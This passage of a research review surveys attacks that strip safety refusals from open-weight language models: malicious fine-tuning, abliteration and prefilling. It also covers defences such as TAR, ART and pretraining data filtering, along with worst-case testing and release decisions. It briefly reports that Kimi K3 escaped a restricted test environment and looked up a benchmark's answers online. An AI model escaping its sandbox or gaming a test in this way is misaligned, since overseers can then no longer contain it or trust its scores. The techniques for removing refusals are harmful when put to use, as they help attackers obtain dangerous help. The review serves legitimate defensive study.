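The competing-objectives attack, which presents harmful answers as educational, was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models, but its average lead over ordinary fine-tuning was small. For every model, at least one attack brought the score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

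"Without losing ability" slightly overstates the result, because the rule allowed models to lose up to a tenth of their score. Some models may also have passed by luck, since a score of 45% on the test's 560 questions has a standard error of about two points, nearly half the permitted drop of 4.5 points. But the average scores were so high across all the attacks that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

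Larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

Rankings of undefended models are harder to interpret, because a model can score low on harmfulness by being incapable rather than well protected. Qwen3 models that had received further training after pretraining were usually less harmful after an attack than the corresponding base models. In the Llama family, the base models were usually less harmful, apparently because instruction tuning taught the other models to write better answers, including harmful ones. Small models also scored lower mainly because they answered badly. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base refused similar shares of requests on average (12% and 10%), but their average harmfulness was 0.76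 and 0.84.

Of the five published defended models, TAR did best. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But the TAR model was already damaged, scoring only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. The CRL model, which was trained to group its representations of harmful prompts together, kept its capability but was no more resistant to malicious attacks than the undefended model. After harmless fine-tuning, though, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

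### Rebuilding seven defences

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using settings from the original papers where they could. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which retrains selected "safety neurons" on refusals) made almost no difference. With these defences, average harmfulness after malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

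The remaining two were Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data into more predictable text. Both reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, less than the 10% expected from guessing. After malicious attacks, average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. The limit on lost capability means little here because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack, and by then these models had too little capability left to be useful to an attacker or anyone else.

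These failures are only partly evidence against the original methods. The team behind RSN-Tune designed it for harmless fine-tuning, and CRL's designers had adversarial prompts and embedding attacks in mind. The replications also went unevenly:

- RSN-Tune showed no benefit against harmless fine-tuning, even when Hossain and colleagues ran the original team's code.
- TAR reduced average harmfulness only from 0.760 to 0.717 in five attacks from its own paper.
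- SDD had little effect at its published learning rate. At a rate 40 times higher, it resisted training on ten examples and lost capability after training on 50 or 100, roughly as its designers intended.
- With CTRL, the loss of capability also occurred without the rewriting step, so the data or the training settings were probably to blame.
- Booster and Targeted Vaccine did protect Llama-2-7B, an older model, against milder attacks. Booster, for example, reduced harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03.

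Booster's success on Llama-2 suggests that the strength of the attack matters a lot. To test this, Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and tuned two defences against it. Booster then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. The weak attack resembles one by a customer who hides a few harmful examples in data for a fine-tuning service, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need to hide anything.

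### Delay and damage as costs to the attacker

Defenders can reply that delaying an attacker is still useful. Qi and colleagues agree that these methods may make attacks harder in some cases. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tamper resistance is largely a matter of making attacks harder, but calls the current barriers "frighteningly low".

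Teams proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in tests by others was several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, earlier claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi and colleagues, but the conference version of their paper claims "hundreds of steps". Even that resistance depends on the fine-tuning settings, as the learning-rate tests in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* showed.

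A delay of a few hundred steps would matter if attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite a warning from research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, that few realistic attackers face such a limit. Finding good training settings may take more effort than the training itself, because it requires skill and many trials. But software can do much of the searching, as it did in the 40-trial searches.

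Lost capability could be a more serious obstacle for an attacker, since extra training time doesn't help if the model has stopped working. But in these experiments, much of the loss occurred before the attack. VAA lowered Zephyr's exam score by 24 points, and TAR also left its model much weaker. Honest users of the defended model are left with that loss, while an attacker can avoid it by choosing an undefended model of similar size. In the CTRAP run on Zephyr, the attack itself caused the damage, but the model kept most of its ability.

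The reply is more convincing when applied to users who aren't trying to remove the safeguards. CRL's results after harmless fine-tuning, and Booster's against the weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, suggest that a defence can make accidental or minor damage less likely. Qi and colleagues count this as progress, as long as developers make clear that they claim nothing more.

### What a claim of durability requires

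Qi and colleagues compare a good claim of resistance to fine-tuning to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of training a model withstands, with how much data and for how many steps. Readers could then judge whether a likely attacker would stay within those limits.

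To support such a claim, the developer has to repeat each attack with different seeds and report the worst result. Five failed runs are not enough, because an attack that succeeds 45% of the time will still fail all five about 5% of the time. If 40 independent runs with the same settings all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 7%. Even that may be too high for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, since an attacker can keep trying.

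The attacks should use well-tested training software, cover the whole range of settings in the claim and include some aimed at the particular defence. This matters because the loss curves for TAR led directly to a more reliable attack. Each attack should also run well past the point where the defence first appears to hold, and the same attack should be run on the undefended model for comparison. If both models become harmful after about the same amount of training, the defence has provided no useful delay, however low its harmfulness score was at an earlier checkpoint.

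The developer should compare the attacked model with the defended one to measure how much capability the attack removed, and the defended model with the original to measure how much the defence removed. The questions used in these comparisons should not have been used to choose the defence's settings. The developer should also keep the test prompts separate from the data for the defence and the attack, try more than one prompt format and include harmless training data.

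The choice of evaluator also matters. Hossain and colleagues used two versions of StrongREJECT, one based on GPT-4o-mini and one on a small fine-tuned model. With GPT-4o-mini, the published TAR model's highest score after an attack was about 0.76. With the fine-tuned evaluator, its average after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The first TAR score is a maximum and the second an average, but seeing only one of them could give a reader a very different impression of TAR.

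None of the three main studies meets all these conditions. Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks and adapted them to the defences, but covered only two defences. Zloczower and colleagues trained for the longest, but used only one seed. Hossain and colleagues searched most widely, but their attacks stopped at 1,024 steps. Running 40 settings with five seeds each on six defences and four models would take 4,800 runs for a single type of attack. A developer testing one defended model before release would need only 200 runs, a reasonable expense for a company that can afford to train the model.

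A developer who claims that a safeguard withstands tampering in general would also have to test it against attacks other than fine-tuning. The RepNoise and TAR teams limited their claims to fine-tuning, but people with the weights can also delete parts of the network or alter its activations as it runs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that evaluations should cover more than adversarial fine-tuning.

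## Whether harmful knowledge remains within reach without fine-tuning

A model trained on a large part of the internet may already contain the information an attacker wants, with only its refusals keeping it from answering. The fine-tuning attacks of 2023 removed refusals with as few as ten examples, far too few to teach a model about all the subjects in the test questions. Defences against malicious fine-tuning assume that an attacker has to train a model to get harmful help from it, so they make little difference if someone can get past the refusals without training.

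Abliteration is one known way to get harmful knowledge out of a chat model without fine-tuning it. The model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and refusal depends largely on a single direction in those activations. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model no longer uses this direction, and the model then tends to treat a harmful request like a harmless one.

Prefilling means writing the start of a model's answer for it, which doesn't change the weights. A language model continues whatever text it has, even if someone else wrote that text in its name. Refusals usually appear in the first few words of an answer, so if the user supplies a cooperative opening, the model may continue it.

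TAR and SEAM prepare a model for harmful training, but neither of these attacks involves any.

### Tests on defended models

Kevin Kuo, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav tested both attacks on TAR and SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). They applied each defence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a classifier to judge the answers. The version of TAR they used protects refusals but isn't designed to remove knowledge. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

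| Benchmark | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
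| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in compliance with harmful requests, from below 10% before an attack to between 16% and 96% after it. The 16% is for TAR on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the 96% is for SEAM on AdvBench. TAR on HarmBench doesn't fit this summary, because the model already complied with 29% of requests before any attack.

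Prefilling alone added at most nine points on the 8-billion-parameter model but worked better on smaller ones. With SEAM on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, prefilling raised the rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%, and adding it to abliteration raised the rate from 41% to 80%. Kuo and colleagues used the same simple opening every time and expect a carefully chosen one to work better.

Kuo and colleagues measured abliteration in a way that favors the attacker. For each request, they tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked. This gave the classifier 96 chances per request to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of answers, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one answer for 62% of requests.

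They also tested a single version of the edit, chosen in advance on other prompts, which better indicates what one modified model would do. With SEAM, the success rate was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. It was only 8% on HarmBench, but five versions were enough to reach 90%. SEAM's weakness therefore doesn't depend on the large number of attempts. With TAR, the single edit reached 6% on BeaverTails, hardly more than the 5% without an attack.

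It is hard to say how well TAR resists abliteration because the reported results conflict. For the full search, which takes the best of 96 versions, the main table gives 33% on HarmBench and a second table gives 77%. The 33% is probably wrong, because five versions picked at random reached 52% and the full search should do at least as well. In a separate experiment with the same base model and benchmark, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests instead of 26%.

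TAR also made the model less capable. Its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. Abliteration lowered the SEAM model's score by only 1.5 points and raised the TAR model's by one point. An attacker who abliterates a SEAM model therefore gets a model that complies with harmful requests and is about as capable as before.

### Training a model to withstand abliteration

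Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). It works like TAR's simulated attacks, with abliteration in place of fine-tuning. At each step, the defender abliterates a copy of the model, choosing the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely, and then changes the original weights to reduce

−γ₁ log L_h(θ̃) + γ₂ L_keep(θ).

Here θ̃ stands for the abliterated weights, L_h for the loss on harmful answers and L_keep for the loss on answers the defender wants to preserve. The first term shrinks as harmful answers become less likely in the abliterated copy. The defender uses the same gradient shortcut as in TAR.

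On Gemma-3-1B, ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced it from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%. When the attack also used prefilling, ART reduced the success rate from 96% to 67% alone, from 76% to 68% with SEAM, and from 66% to 56% with TAR. However, the model with ART alone refused 11% of harmless requests, while the original model refused none.

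Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how the defences combine.

| Defence | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) | After abliteration (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning, so a defender would have to combine it with another defence. With the best combination, the model still complied with 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence of this kind will remain exploitable as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

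*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study at the 2026 ICML conference, covers a wider range of safeguards. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with a self-destruction defence, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. One type of attack combined malicious system prompts with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusals inside the model. Harmful responses increased substantially under these attacks. The SafeLM results suggest that starting safety training early isn't enough if attackers can still stop the model from refusing. The study recommends testing models against changes to their prompts, activations and weights before release.

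### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, suppressing its refusals won't reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous knowledge out by filtering the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

O'Brien and colleagues built a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 91% of documents. In the full pipeline, they then used a small language model to select which of the rest to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

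They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They found that the filtered models lost no ability on unrelated subjects. To test for hazardous knowledge, they used WMDP's biology questions but first removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question. In the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also tested the models without showing the options side by side, and in this harder format the filtered models did no better than chance.

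For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Each run took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models still resisted the attack substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models defended only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, a test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text.

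This is the strongest resistance to relearning in any of the experiments described here, but 17 hours on two GPUs is not much for an organised group, and a longer attack might have got further. The models were also weak by current standards, since the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. Filtering also works better for factual subjects than for harms that need only general skills, since a model that writes well can write a threatening letter without having seen one.

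O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This often raised scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them, perhaps because the false papers still made the models more familiar with biology and helped them guess.

### Supplying the missing documents

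A model can use information it has only just read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but fine-tuning removed this protection too. None of the defences or combinations they tried withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents.

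O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little. This is a fair point when the document contains the whole answer. It is less convincing if the attacker needs help understanding the document or combining it with others, and newer models are much better at giving that help than the ones in these tests.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used data removal on a far larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters. The company wanted to avoid extending what AI can do in cyberattacks while keeping the model good at ordinary programming.

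*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the step meant to reduce its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. That step therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, so a model that gets better at finding faults in code will probably also get better at exploiting them.

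The removal also came late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so it would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The model is therefore a weaker test of the approach than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new networks, Kimi matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Kimi was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Kimi might have done even better without the removal, but the released version is clearly still a capable attacker.

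Moonshot's scores do not show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. An attacker would have to find suitable training material, but it would be easy to find. Looking the information up might be even easier. Constantin writes that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, so a model of this type can find some of the information it lacks by itself.

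### No information, and recovery in one step

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that the absence of harmful information from a model's weights doesn't imply that an attacker would need many training steps to put it back. A developer therefore can't certify a model as safe just by showing that its weights contain no harmful information, although the resistance of the filtered models suggests this approach.

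Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. For filtering, the two quantities are the harmful dataset and the released weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions.

In their simplest example, the input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y equals X. The model has one weight, a, and outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, without having used any harmful data. Both measures of information are then zero, because the output is always zero and so contains no information about Y, and the weight contains no information about the harmful dataset.

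Since X² = 1, the loss on every harmful example is

L(a) = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)².

The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1. The model now gives the right answer every time. A guarantee based only on these measures has to cover this model too, so it can't rule out recovery in one step.

Adding a second weight shows what the measures miss. The output is now abX, and both models in the table always output zero before the attack.

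| Released weights | Gradient for a and b | Weights after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | −1 and 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | Always correct |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 and 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | No change, however long training lasts |

Neither model contains any information, and both give the same outputs, but gradient descent restores one immediately and never restores the other. The speed of recovery depends on how the output changes when the weights change, which mutual information does not measure.

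Conversely, the behaviour can disappear while the information stays. Suppose a model with a single weight learns one harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1, at a learning rate of 0.5. The weight moves from 0 to +0.5 or −0.5. Ten harmless examples then each halve the weight, leaving it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is now almost zero, but its sign still identifies the label. Retraining this model takes practically as long as training one that was never given the example.

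An experiment with BERT-tiny supports the same conclusion. After Rosati and colleagues taught the model a task and then erased it from the weights, relearning the task took 252 steps on average, compared with 75 for a copy that had never learned it. The extra delay must have come from how the erasure changed the weights. In one run, rescaling some of the weights so that the changes cancelled out left all the model's answers the same but cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

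### What the proof means for filtering

The ability in the one-step example is easy to restore because the input already contains the answer, so a single change that makes the model use it fixes every case. Some harmful abilities may be similar, especially where a model has all the relevant scientific knowledge and lacks only the last connection.

If a model lacks a thousand unrelated facts, training it on half of them won't teach it the rest. The attacker has to supply each one, however quickly the model learns. Filtering the training data can therefore deprive attackers of knowledge they don't already have, but an attacker who does have it may be able to teach it to the model quickly.

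Rosati and colleagues also trained the strictly filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs each. They then repeated the training after rescaling weights in ways that left each model's answers unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Typical steps to 60% on the training questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
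| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

The filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions disappeared after rescaling, and the unfiltered model could be made to look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that filtering may therefore have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they compared a filtered model that they had sped up with an unfiltered model that they hadn't, and an attacker could try to speed up either. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the filtered model still scored six points lower, though with only three runs a gap of that size could be due to chance.

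The attack also used exam questions instead of the scientific text used in *Deep Ignorance*, and it lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000. Some of the improvement may reflect better guessing. A fairer comparison would speed up both models as much as possible, train them on the same scientific text for thousands of steps, and then test them on facts both in the text and outside it.

Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues make the narrower claim, which their results support, that the proof limits certification. They accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. To guarantee a delay, a developer would have to show that no allowed attack can make fast progress, even if it first rescales the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested four training runs on each model as released, so their 10,000 steps are a good result against those attacks but not a minimum for every attacker.

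## What the evidence means for decisions to release weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. Independent researchers overcame most of the published defences they tried, and abliteration can remove refusals without any training. The decision therefore depends mainly on what the model can do without its refusals, what people can already get elsewhere, and what they would lose if the weights stayed private.

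People who accept this evidence still disagree about what to do. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 after concluding that even a maliciously fine-tuned version would add little risk. Henderson and colleagues, like Tamirisa and colleagues, value safeguards that make misuse harder even if they don't prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues would remove dangerous knowledge before release, as Moonshot AI tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

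Others would delay or withhold the most capable models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend staged release above one level of risk and no release above a higher one. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework together. Gomes, by contrast, wants weights to stay widely available and argues that restricting them may make people less safe.

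A developer can hold several of these views at once. OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, and Z.AI publishes some of the most capable open weights.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most developers of open models used to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test. Before releasing the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, which has 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

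The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for answers that score well.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it access to a computer terminal and trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

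They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Worse on every test |
| With other open models | Generally the best, but often by little | Not compared |
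| Effect of the malicious training | Large on several tests, mostly from removing refusals and adding browsing | Small, and within the margin of error |

In one biology test, the released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability. However, the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

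In the hacking tests, every model failed on the simulated networks unless given hints. The fine-tuned model's problems were mostly general, such as managing time badly and giving up on good approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

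OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies this work to two questions about release. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in either field. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

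That second finding mostly concerns gpt-oss before the malicious training. The fine-tuned version generally scored higher than the other open models, and on tests by the non-profit SecureBio it beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by about three to five points. But the team hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. A fair comparison would require training every model the same way, which the team didn't have the capacity to do.

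The test has other gaps. The training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the team did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with better data might have got further, although few attackers have OpenAI's training methods.

### Comparing a release with earlier releases

The comparison with other open models estimates marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible. This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one, but it can fail badly over many decisions.

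If developers agree that a new model may score at most three points more than the best available open model on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases in a row could each follow the rule and together raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so in its first question, using a ceiling that doesn't move when someone else publishes a more dangerous model.

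A worst-case test can also measure how much a defence helps. The developer could give the same attackers the same budget on a defended and an undefended copy, then compare the most dangerous version they get from each. If the scores match, the defence shouldn't affect the decision to release the weights. OpenAI's refusal training would have made no difference on this test, since the team removed it in the first step. The milder form of data removal also did little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

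### Testing the open releases of 2026

Tse and colleagues call fine-tuning a model for the worst case "a necessary step" before open release. They want developers to judge what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, and to retest after any material change to the training data, methods or tools. One of China's leading developers is a co-author, so the advice now has support beyond OpenAI.

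Z.AI also relied on other evidence when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model in controlled environments to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and outperformed two leading American models. Z.AI published such scores and gave selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model. It then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A benchmark score measures what the model can already do, which may be less than what it could do after an attacker fine-tuned it.

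The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI also added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version whose hacking skills had not been reduced is closer to a worst-case test. That version's score gives a rough idea of what an attacker could reach by restoring the missing skills. An attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking could score higher.

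Outside evaluators have supplied much of the other evidence. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and runs its models behind a service with protections that no open release can have, so the contrast reflects the form of release as much as the quality of the safety training. The result for GLM-5.3 is still striking because the attacks took so little effort.

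GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

In July, AISI had tested two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, and the testers asked again. They made no special effort to improve the models' performance, so the results probably understate what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's reassuring 2025 finding about hacking can't be assumed to hold for models like these.

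### Careless users and determined ones

Many users mean no harm but can still weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how organisations take fine-tuned models from public collections and use them without repeating the original safety training. A company might download a model that someone had adapted for writing code, build a customer service tool on it, and never learn that the adaptation had damaged the model's refusals.

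It is much easier to stop these users from accidentally removing a safeguard, because they have no wish to defeat it. They choose settings that suit their own task and stop when it works, so the model's behaviour after typical training matters most to them. If ordinary fine-tuning ruins the refusals in 30% of projects and a defence reduces that to 5%, the defence prevents most of the accidents.

The same 5% would not deter a determined attacker, who can repeat the training until it works, look for whatever the designers overlooked, or switch to abliteration. The average result therefore describes only the first group's risk. For determined attackers, the relevant measure is the worst result, and a defence can fail completely on that while doing well on average.

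Careless users will cooperate, so a measure such as the null-space projector doesn't need to be hidden or hard to remove. A developer who cares mainly about accidents may therefore do more good by publishing an easy tool for safe fine-tuning than by building resistance into the weights and making the model somewhat less capable.

Between these groups are people who would misuse a model if it were easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. The best argument for making safeguards harder to remove is that someone with a passing impulse to cause harm will probably give up if removing the refusals takes a week of skilled work.

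### One altered copy for everyone

Making malicious fine-tuning harder only hinders people who have to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of the original developer. They point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download.

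Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 100 of them know how to remove its refusals. A good defence makes the removal so difficult that only one person can still do it.

| Model | Can remove the refusals | Have a harmful model if nobody shares | Have access if one person shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defended | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The defence prevents 99% of the misuse if nobody who breaks it shares the modified weights. Once someone shares them, it prevents none, however much harder it made the attack for everyone else. The defence should therefore be judged by whether it can stop the most capable person who is willing to publish the result.

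This happens quickly with popular models. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a start-up named Abliteration that removed the refusals from GLM-5.3. The start-up launched the altered model on 31 August, less than three weeks after Axios reported on the original. The company says the model keeps its reasoning and programming abilities and is meant for tasks such as offensive security and testing. The model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers don't need to know how abliteration works or own a computer that could run the model.

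A hosting business can spread the cost of hardware over many customers, who might not have the hardware to run a frontier model themselves. This weakens the common reply that such models are too large for most people to run. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a criminal market in access to open models, like those that already exist for malware and stolen passwords.

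The argument has limits. Somebody who had spent millions on an attack might keep or sell the result rather than share it. A downloaded copy may also be broken, less capable than advertised or booby-trapped. Attackers also have to repeat the work for each new model, so a defence that held for several months after every release would keep the newest abilities from most people for that long, though delays of a few hundred training steps fall far short of this.

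The same argument applies to knowledge that a developer has filtered out of the training data. If one expert puts it back into the model and publishes the result, everyone can download that version. But restoring it requires someone who has the knowledge and is willing to publish it in this form, which rules out more people than removing refusals does.

### Models tagged as uncensored

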